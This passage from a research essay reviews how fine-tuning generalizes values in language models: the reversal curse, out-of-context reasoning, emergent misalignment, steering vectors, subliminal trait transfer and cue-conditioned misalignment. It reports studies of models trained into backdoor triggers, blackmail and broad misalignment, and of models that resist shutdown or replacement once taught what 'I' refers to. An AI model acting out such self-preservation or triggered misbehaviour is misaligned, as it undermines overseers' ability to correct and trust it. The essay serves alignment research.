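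One is inconsistency. A network represents a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to write it, and what it learns about one representation may not reach the other. The other is entanglement. Suppose two names activate overlapping sets of neurons, with activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the first person's representation $a$ by

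$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $b$ the second person's representation. The second term has nothing to do with the first person and grows with the overlap between the names. Wang and Sun built a network that predicts representations of concepts instead of words. It learned to reverse facts, but did so less well the more entities shared a first or last name. If values behave in the same way, an aversion to one company could fail to reach the company's other name and also spill over to an unrelated company whose name looks similar.

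A model can pass a reversal test without forming one concept of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that training models to fill in hidden words raised reverse accuracy on the fictitious celebrities from near zero to 86% for BERT and 45% for Gemma-3 4B. Accuracy fell to 0% when the training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, so that the models never had to predict it. The models had learned the reverse only because training had covered that prediction.

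They then compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear classifier could not use the difference in activations to tell a fact's reverse from some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. However, they took the activations from the point just before the answer, where the model is about to write a different word in each direction, so we would expect some distance even if both answers drew on one stored fact. A linear classifier would also miss a nonlinear link. Still, if the two directions shared a stored fact, we would expect the activations for a fact to be closer to those for its reverse than to those for unrelated facts, and the researchers found little sign of that.

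### The curse in newer models

The gap has become much smaller for facts from pretraining. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A question counted as direct if it followed the order of the Wikipedia text. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones about facts it could complete in their original context. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Rewording a question without changing its direction had no significant effect on any of the models.

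In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models encode the association in both directions and have trouble only recalling it. But the objection to the earlier multiple-choice result applies here too, because a model can check each option in the forward direction. Reasoning may help similarly, by letting the model propose candidates and check them.

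These results do not show that newer models avoid the reversal curse when they learn something new. A well-known fact probably appears in both orders somewhere in the pretraining data, so a model can answer both questions without reversing anything. Coda-Forno and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to Gemma-3 4B, a 2025 model, and it still scored near zero on reversed facts. Fine-tuning on values resembles this case more than it resembles pretraining, because the dataset is small and every example may follow the same order.

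### From facts to values

A value is usually a conditional rule, and a true conditional can become false when reversed. "I refuse requests that would deceive a customer" does not imply that every request I refuse would deceive a customer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that, for facts too, swapping the two halves of a statement does not always give a valid inverse, and that a test that counts every swapped statement as correct may reward a mistake.

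Values do support other inferences that resemble reversal. A model that learns an aversion to something under one name should have the same aversion to it under another name. A model that can state a value should act on it, and a model that has learned a rule from cases should be able to state it. These inferences can fail for different reasons, and the reversal curse, strictly defined, explains only some of the failures.

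### One thing under two names

Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have discussed the morning star and the evening star, which are both the planet Venus. Suppose a woman wants to see the morning star and has no interest in the evening star. If she stays indoors when the evening star is out, we would conclude that she doesn't know the planet she wants to see is outside, not that she cares about the words "morning star". Once she learns that the two are the same, she will probably go out. If she still stays indoors, her desire must depend on something other than the planet. That could be the name, but it could also be the sight of Venus at dawn, which is a concept rather than a word.

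A language model that doesn't carry a value from one name to another may likewise lack the belief that both names refer to the same thing. The reversal curse makes this more likely. Suppose developers train a purchasing model to avoid a supplier called Corvane, and its training data also includes the sentence "Corvane trades as Pellworth". Training on that sentence teaches the model to recall Pellworth from Corvane, but not Corvane from Pellworth, which is what it needs when Pellworth appears in a catalogue. It will then buy from Pellworth even if its aversion is to the company rather than to the name.

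The control is to state the identity in the prompt, where models can use it in either direction, and to ask the model separately which company owns Pellworth. But the statement also puts the word "Corvane" into the prompt, and a model averse to the word might avoid Pellworth for that reason alone. A further condition should mention Corvane without giving the identity, such as by stating that Pellworth is Corvane's rival. The table gives invented rates at which a model would avoid Pellworth in favour of an unknown supplier, so 50% means indifference. All four models avoid Corvane itself 95% of the time.

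| What the model has learned | Pellworth alone | "Pellworth is Corvane" | "Pellworth is Corvane's rival" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the company, identity unknown | 50% | 93% | 50% |
| Avoid the company, identity known | 92% | 94% | 50% |
| Avoid an option labelled "Corvane" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Avoid any option described with "Corvane" | 50% | 92% | 91% |

With Pellworth alone, three of the four models look the same, although one of them has exactly the value its developers wanted. Invented names also avoid the problem of Venus at dawn.

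Only some of the earlier tests include this control. In the Sokoban test, the prompt stated what each new name meant, and the models still answered with the old names, so a missing belief cannot explain their failure. A paraphrase test doesn't define the new terms. A model that refuses to lie about a "refurbished phone" but agrees to lie about a "reconditioned handset" may not know that the terms mean the same thing, so the experimenter should define the second term in the prompt before concluding that the wording caused the difference.

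The closest experiment with two names tested a behaviour that the models had only read about, not an aversion. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. Other training documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. They then asked how Latent's AI assistant would respond to a question, without mentioning Pangolin or German. The best model behaved as described in only 9% of cases, averaged over the seven chatbots. With one of the prompts, however, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, so they could sometimes connect the two documents. No condition stated the link between company and chatbot in the prompt, so the low score may reflect a failure to combine two facts from training.

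### A value stated, then acted on

The same chatbot study shows that a model can learn to state a rule long before it acts on the rule. After training on one sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times, GPT-3 behaved as described in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before training. Training on 300 different paraphrases instead raised this to 17%. Even the smallest models learned to repeat the descriptions when asked, but the ability to act on them improved mainly with model size. These models are old, and more recent experiments have changed models' choices by training them on statements about themselves.

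Word order also affects whether models follow instructions they were trained on. In another experiment, Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions that assigned a fixed answer to a question, along with examples of most of the instructions being followed. When the instructions had the form "Answer this question with this answer", the models followed more than 80% of those for which they had seen no example. When the form was "Answer with this answer when you see this question", they followed fewer than 7%. The second form puts the answer before the question, so it trains the model to predict the question from the answer, while following the instruction requires producing the answer from the question.

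By analogy, a model might learn less from "Refuse when a request would deceive a customer" than from "When a request would deceive a customer, refuse". Nobody seems to have tested this. The effect would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because the answers there were arbitrary, such as the title of a favourite childhood book. A pretrained model already associates deception with wrongdoing and can use that association whichever half of the sentence comes first.

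A model may also know a rule without knowing that the rule applies to it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues give the example of Brad Pitt waking with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model may learn that a certain assistant never deceives customers without believing that it is that assistant. Its dishonesty would then be weak evidence of how well it understood the rule.

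RL can make a model habitually do something it has only read about. In the same study, the researchers rewarded a Llama model that had read about Pangolin for writing positive film reviews, with a much larger, undisclosed reward for writing in German. The prompt named Pangolin but did not mention German. After 500 training steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time, while a version that had not read about Pangolin never found the larger reward. Afterwards, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the behaviour no longer depended on the name that had first led the model to it.

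### A rule learned from cases, then stated

Most training on values goes in the other direction, with the model seeing decisions and having to infer the rule behind them. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of fictitious decision-makers, each of whom gave random weights to five attributes of a product, such as its price. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the models saw 5,000 example choices but never the weights. They learned to choose accordingly, and when they reported the weights they were using, their reports correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the models before fine-tuning had almost no correlation with those weights, so the trained models were not relying on common sense. A second round of training, on accurate reports, raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for kinds of choice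 it had not covered.

A model can learn to choose by a rule well before it can state the rule. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to report the weights accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report.

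The delay seems to depend on where in the network the preference is stored. Atkinson and colleagues removed the fine-tuning changes one layer after another and found that the model that reported its preferences accurately stored them five or six layers earlier than the one that didn't. They then took a 14-billion-parameter model that normally failed to report its preferences and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which made its reports markedly more accurate. A preference may need to be stored early for the layers that put things into words to use it; otherwise it can affect only the model's choice.

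They also found that the internal components used for choosing and for reporting were more similar in models that reported accurately (a similarity of 0.34) than in models that did not (0.08). But all the accurate models were built on the 3,000-step version and all the inaccurate ones on the 1,000-step version, so the higher similarity may reflect longer training rather than accuracy. Without this confound, the result would be good evidence that both tasks rely on a single representation.

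Going from a behaviour back to a name is also hard. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models that had learned descriptions of named chatbots saw examples of one chatbot's behaviour and had to identify the chatbot. They mostly failed, but GPT-4o recognised the German-speaking Pangolin. This test is closer to the original reversal curse, since the descriptions went from name to behaviour.

A prohibition can be hard to report for a simpler reason. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Agarwal trained some versions by SFT on recipes that replaced the five ingredients, and others by RL with a reward for leaving them out. The table gives the models' results on 100 new dishes.

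| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out all five when choosing ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Named at least one when asked what a professional chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Average number named as ingredients to avoid | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the untrained model named some of the five only because it was willing to mention them. It had no prohibition to report, so the row doesn't show a loss of self-knowledge. The row about chefs suggests that the models had learned to avoid writing the words, even in answers about other people's cooking. A model that avoids the word "butter" cannot report that it avoids butter. The value had attached to words, and it did so more strongly under RL because the reward penalised the five words in any context.

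Agarwal tried to correct this with a reward for leaving the ingredients out of the model's own recipes and including them in a chef's. The model ended up including them almost everywhere. Adding 20 examples to the SFT data in which the model listed its five prohibitions didn't help either. A fairer test of whether the models learned the prohibitions would be to ask them about each ingredient and accept "yes" or "no", so that a model could report a prohibition without writing the ingredient's name.

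## Evidence that fine-tuning shifts whole concepts

Agarwal's recipe models seem to have learned to avoid writing five words. But in other experiments, training on one narrow subject changed models' answers to questions that shared no vocabulary with it. These experiments are the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can change something broader than a model's response to familiar wording.

### Emergent misalignment

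The best-known example is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 pre-registered questions.

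A rule about the wording of requests cannot explain this. If the model had learned only to write flawed code when a request resembled the training tasks, its answers about dictators would not have changed, because questions about dictators don't resemble those tasks. The code itself doesn't explain the change either, because the broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same vulnerable code with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed, so the first model seems to have learned something like ill intent.

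However, most of the first model's answers were still acceptable, and the rate depends on the format and context of the question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families and sizes, but that researchers still disagree about why it spreads so far. It also notes that models trained on different bad examples can be misaligned in different ways, which a single overall rate would not show.

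### Broad changes that follow no clear concept

A change on unrelated questions does not by itself show that a concept has shifted. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 examples each, one to name teams from the American South as its favourites and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

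Both models' political answers changed a lot, but in much the same way. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both often rated their support for the immigration enforcement agency ICE at 0 out of 9, where the original had answered 5. When Terry asked the models to explain their most extreme answers, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. The answers may have changed because the training taught both models to state opinions, which the original model usually denied having. The training may also have made them less coherent.

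In both studies, answers changed on subjects that the training never mentioned. The insecure-code result is better evidence of a shifted concept because it has a control in which the same code had much less effect when it was given an innocent purpose. Terry's two datasets were meant as controls for each other, and comparing them showed that the regional association did not cause the change.

### A character that the model already had

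Nadaf compares two explanations of emergent misalignment. In one, the model infers from the bad examples what kind of character is writing, and adopts that character everywhere. In the other, the misalignment spreads as a by-product of optimisation, because some internal changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. The first explanation predicts that the character exists inside the model before training on the bad examples.

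Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the activations over the response therefore came from how the prompt described the speaker. For each of four unrelated subjects, including code, Nadaf reduced these differences to a few directions. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. About 82% of the overlap lay outside the directions for writing style, so style does not explain most of it.

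Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a narrow fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

The second result is more convincing than the removal result, because the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. That alone could explain why nothing spread. GRASP, the method described earlier, prevented harmful answers while preserving nearly all of the coding task, so a model can learn the narrow task without also learning to give harmful answers.

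Nadaf's attempt to repeat the security-course control also gives reason for caution about the original result. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, and those trained on the educational version did so in 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the expected order. On a more sensitive measure, taken at the first training step, insecure code did push the model further towards misaligned answers than the educational version. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both produced, and training on harmless chat pushed harder than either. At this scale, the apparent intent behind the examples had a small effect.

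### One constant vector

Emergent misalignment resembles out-of-context reasoning, in which a model acts on something its training data implies but its prompt doesn't state. An early example was the chatbot Pangolin, which answered in German because other documents said it did. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind this reasoning in Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained the model on examples where the chosen option was always risky or always safe, but was never labelled as such. They then tested whether the model would describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious.

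They used LoRA, a common and cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it. For an input $x$, the layer's output becomes

$$Wx + BAx$$

If $B$ has only one column and $A$ only one row, $BAx$ always points along the same line, and only its size and sign depend on the input. Wang, Engels and colleagues used 64 columns and rows, which would allow a different direction for every input. But the vectors LoRA added while the model processed a training example and a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar almost always lay along a single line.

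Fine-tuning had therefore roughly added the same vector $v$ to each activation $h$. To test this, the researchers froze the model and trained only a vector, which worked at least as well as LoRA on every task except one involving a hidden trigger. For the model trained to choose safely, they also checked which words LoRA's vector made more likely. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering", and words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada and Russian, but also "clarinet". Since most of these words have related meanings across several languages, the vector seems to represent the concept of caution rather than a particular word.

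Emergent misalignment fits the view that fine-tuning shifts whole concepts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) averages such shifts into vectors and adds them to a model's activations to produce misaligned answers in other subjects.

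### What a constant vector can and cannot do

Suppose refusal depends on a weighted sum of the activation, $u \cdot h$, computed in a later part of the network. Adding $v$ changes that sum by the same amount, $u \cdot v$, for every request. In the earlier formula for the log-odds of refusal, $b + 2W + 4M$, the vector raises $b$ without changing the weights on familiar wording ($W$) and deception ($M$). The table shows the effect of raising $b$ from −3 to 0.

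| Request | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, familiar words | 95% | 99.8% |
| Deceptive, new words | 73% | 98% |
| Honest, familiar words | 27% | 88% |
| Honest, new words | 5% | 50% |

Rewording a deceptive request now makes almost no difference, and $S$ falls from 0.22 to 0.02, because the vector does not depend on the input. For the same reason, the vector also affects requests where the value does not apply. The model now refuses most honest requests that use familiar words, and $C$ falls from 0.68 to 0.12. Paraphrase tests alone would make the vector look like an improvement.

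A real network is not a weighted sum, and the task with the hidden trigger shows why that matters. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained the model to choose riskily when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safely otherwise. A single vector, always added at the same place, was enough to produce this conditional behaviour. Their tentative explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which the model decides how much to draw on each earlier token. It scores an earlier token by multiplying a query $q$, computed from the current activation, with that token's key $k$. If $Q$ is the matrix that computes the query, adding $v$ changes the score to

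$$(q + Qv) \cdot k = q \cdot k + (Qv) \cdot k$$

The extra term depends on $k$, so it can be large for the trigger and small for everything else. When the researchers restored the original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working. A constant vector can therefore make a model respond to something specific in the prompt, which could be either a word or a concept. But this model failed the out-of-context test, in which it was asked whether it had such a trigger.

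In two other tasks, the model learned from scattered clues that "City 12345" was a particular real city, or that a string of letters stood for a mathematical function. These tasks needed a different setup, in which the researchers added the vector only at the codename. The model could then answer new questions about the real city, so the codename had come to evoke a whole concept. The change still depended on the codename appearing in the prompt.

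Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that training finds a representation of the concept that the model already has. Some of their results fit this explanation poorly. For one function, five training runs with different random seeds produced vectors that had little in common and did not resemble the difference between the model's activations for the function's real name and its codename. On the codename tasks, LoRA in a single layer generalized, but LoRA in all layers, which is closer to ordinary practice, almost entirely failed to.

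### Whether the vectors share a concept

If insecure code and reckless gambles both teach a model to be careless, fine-tuning on each might produce similar vectors. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They fine-tuned models on risky choices, on insecure code, and on a word game in which the model had to make the other player say a secret word. They then asked the models about their own behaviour, such as whether they wrote secure or insecure code. In each case, a single vector reproduced nearly all of the effect of fine-tuning.

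The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, where 1 would mean the same direction. That is weak evidence by itself, since Wang, Engels and colleagues got dissimilar vectors even for one task. But models also described themselves as the training would predict only 10% to 22% of the time with a vector from the other task, compared with 76% or more with a vector from the same task.

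Nadaf, by contrast, found closely aligned directions in models trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. But Bozoukov and colleagues were testing whether a model could describe what it had learned. A model may need separate knowledge to report that its code is insecure and to report that it likes to gamble, even if one careless character drives both behaviours.

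### Readable traces of narrow training

A constant vector should be present even when the model reads something irrelevant. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, confirmed this in 33 models that were narrowly trained, for example to believe false facts about baking or to give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on the first few tokens of random web pages, averaged the difference between their activations, and translated it into words. The words for the baking model included "culinary", and adding the difference to the model's activations made it write about cakes when asked for a joke.

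The researchers gave these activation results to GPT-5, acting as an investigator, and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. It identified the general purpose in 91% of cases with five questions to the models. An investigator without the activation results identified it in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a permanent push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them, and the training data contains no other text on which it would raise the loss. When they removed the trace, the models did worse on their training texts. Two of the three models tested did better on ordinary web text, as expected if the trace is overfitting.

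Adding unrelated text to the training data penalizes the constant push. One unrelated text for every ten training texts substantially weakened the traces, and with equal numbers of each, the investigator usually could not identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, but two other models still learned most of them. Those two models must have stored the facts without needing a strong constant push.

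These experiments may not generalize to real assistants. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after the broad training that turns a model into a chatbot, which mixes many subjects. Developers who train an assistant to be honest usually mix the honesty examples with thousands of ordinary tasks, where a constant push would often be unhelpful. Training therefore favors learning when the value applies. The model could learn this from the wording or from the meaning, and the constant-vector account does not predict which.

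### Training on what "I" refers to

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, October 2026) gives better evidence that training can affect choices selectively even when the training data contains no examples of those choices. Hao and Ho trained versions of five open models on answers to questions about the model's identity. One version of each model was taught that it was its parameters, and others were taught that they were the running process, the family of related models, the current goal, or a set of preferences. Each version's 1,200 training dialogues also covered what would end it. For example, the version taught that it was its parameters was also taught that it would end when no copy of them existed. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

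They then proposed ending one of the five things while keeping the others. The second column of the table shows how much more often each version rejected ending the thing it identified with than the untrained model did. In another test, a maintainer wanted to shut the model down, delete its parameters, and give its work either to an identical copy running elsewhere or to an unrelated model. The last two columns show how often the models approved. All figures are averages over the five models.

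| What "I" refers to | Change in rejecting its end | Approved an identical replacement | Approved an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 47% | 58% |
| Parameters | +45 points | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% |

The change in how often the models rejected a proposal depended on what the proposal would end. In 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal concerned one of the other four things, they rejected it less often than before. A constant push towards self-protection would have made them reject every proposal more often.

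The models' choices in the replacement test follow from the definitions, so the models probably did not just learn to object when someone wants to delete "parameters". The proposals used much the same vocabulary as the training data, and the maintainer deletes the parameters in both versions, so a model that had learned only to react to the word would object to both. The models that identified with their parameters usually approved when a copy survived and usually objected when none did. The models that identified with the running process objected to both versions, because that process ends in both.

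The definitions specify only what would count as ending, so the wish to continue existing came from elsewhere, probably from pretraining, since human writing is full of characters who do not want to die. If so, fine-tuning taught the models what "I" refers to, and they connected it to a concern they could already express. Hao and Ho used a single random seed, and their multiple-choice scenarios do not show what the models would do with real control over a computer. They also did not rename the five things, which would directly test the effect of the wording.

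### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning fits neither the view that values attach to words nor the view that they attach to concepts in the training examples. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher language model that it loved owls and had it write number sequences. They removed any sequences that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way.

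The training data did not contain the word "owl" or anything about owls. A model would have learned to write numbers whether it learned surface features or what the examples had in common.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student began as the same network. A simplified version of the argument starts with a teacher whose parameters differ from the student's by a small change $\Delta$. On any input, their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, with $\eta$ the size of the step. Comparing this movement with the teacher's change gives

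$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the preference for owls is part of $\Delta$, imitating the teacher's numbers can transfer some of it to the student. The argument does not guarantee that the preference will appear. If the student starts as a different network, it has its own $J$, and the sum can be negative.

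In the owl experiment, however, the teacher got its preference from a prompt, so its parameters had not changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a prompt acts much like a constant vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector by imitating the numbers. Cancelling the student's vector removed more than half of its new preference. When the vector was removed from the teacher while it still had the prompt, the student picked up almost none of the preference. For four animals, including frogs and rabbits, adding the vector did not make the original model name the animal, and none of these preferences passed to a student.

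Wang, Engels and colleagues found the same mechanism, but here the student learns the vector from data unrelated to its meaning. The same vector in the activations makes the model name owls when asked about animals and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student can learn the vector from those numbers and then name owls when asked about animals.

### Whether teacher and student must be the same model

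In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not require the teacher and student to share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* had argued in August that it does, because only nearly identical networks would connect the same numbers to the same preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained thousands of small students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, using the Pythia and OLMo model families. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every comparable student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, and the typical increase among those students.

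| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting values, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting values and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
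| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

With number sequences, the trait can pass between different models, but the effect is usually small. When students instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, students that were the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. Part of that transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names even where no animal appeared in the text. Leaving the names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

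Tang and colleagues also tested what in the numbers carries the preference. They replaced every number with a random one, chosen in proportion to how often the teacher began a sequence with it. This destroyed any pattern within the sequences, but 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In some models, then, a surface statistic is enough to pass on a preference for an animal. This may not be true of larger models, because earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in them.

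### Faithful paraphrases

In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference can also pass from one model to another through ordinary prose whose meaning is fixed. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software. A second model checked each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded any that changed the original meaning or contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that had not been given the preference.

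| Animal | Increase in preference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | Yes |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | Yes |
| Owl | +3.6 points | No |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Yes |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Yes |

The effect persisted when the sentences insulted the animal. A teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased claims such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies", and its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so training on sentences about dolphins does not by itself explain the rise. But the neutral paraphrases did not lower the preference either, perhaps because learning to paraphrase an opinion does not push a model to adopt it. If so, the insults put little pressure on the preference. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that only two of the five animals showed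 a strong effect and that no people checked the paraphrases.

It is also uncertain whether students acquire a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that in nearly all such tests the teacher likes the thing it is tested on. A student that names dolphins more often may like them, or the idea of a dolphin may come to mind more easily. A teacher that hates dolphins would distinguish these explanations. If its student also named dolphins as its favourite, the concept would have passed on without the preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the effect extends to similar traits. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour is emerald may pass on related colours. That fits a shift towards a group of related concepts better than a shift towards a single word.

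### Why filtering the training data often fails

Developers can try to remove an unwanted trait from a model by filtering out the training examples that seem to teach it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) shows how poorly this can work. The traits included tendencies to doubt that the year is 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The same team's earlier work, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, traced most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pretraining and SFT rather than RL.

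The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts. The model acquired both traits, confusion about dates and blackmail, when the example answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when they came from two other companies' models. Removing the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date barely reduced the confusion about dates. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with the other models' answers eliminated the confusion. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail when they removed 540 prompts that involved role-play or replaced Gemini's answers to them.

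The difference between removing and replacing examples can be explained by which rules still fit the data. After the date prompts are removed, no example shows how to treat dates, so the model can treat them in any way that fits the other 9,266 answers. Replacement answers show it what to do instead, as the counterexamples did in the toy calculation about honesty and formality. The two interventions therefore show that the remaining examples could also produce the trait, not that the removed ones were unimportant.

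It is unclear how the remaining answers produce the trait. Some may contain mild versions that the filter missed. Training on them may also make the model act like a particular sort of assistant, including that assistant's other habits, much as training on insecure code seems to have given models a character. Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning less likely, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different initial weights. The October results weaken that argument, though they also suggest that transfer between different models through the text alone would be small. The traits' strength in the students did not closely match their strength in the teachers, which is a better reason to doubt that the students were simply copying the teachers.

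## Values tied to a format, a setting or the assistant's name

Fine-tuning can change a model broadly without affecting its answers to ordinary questions, because the change appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. The model has learned both a disposition and a condition for showing it. The disposition may apply far beyond the training examples even if the condition is as superficial as a code template.

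### Misalignment behind a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue from the training data. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

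| Training | Model | Cue in the test | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | Fishing, seafood or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Answer must be a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Answer must be a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
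| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Answer must be a Python string | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Question presented as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fish row gives the range over three questions, and the other rows give averages over eight. With the cue present, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and lied about subjects unrelated to their training, so their misalignment was as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

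Harmless training afterwards worked much better than mixing. The 0.4% rate with the cue is about ten times the rate without it, but far below 22%. The teaching result also varied by model. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom cue. Still, the GPT-4.1 result weakens the security-course control in the original insecure-code experiment, because some of the broad misalignment remained on prompts that resembled the innocent requests.

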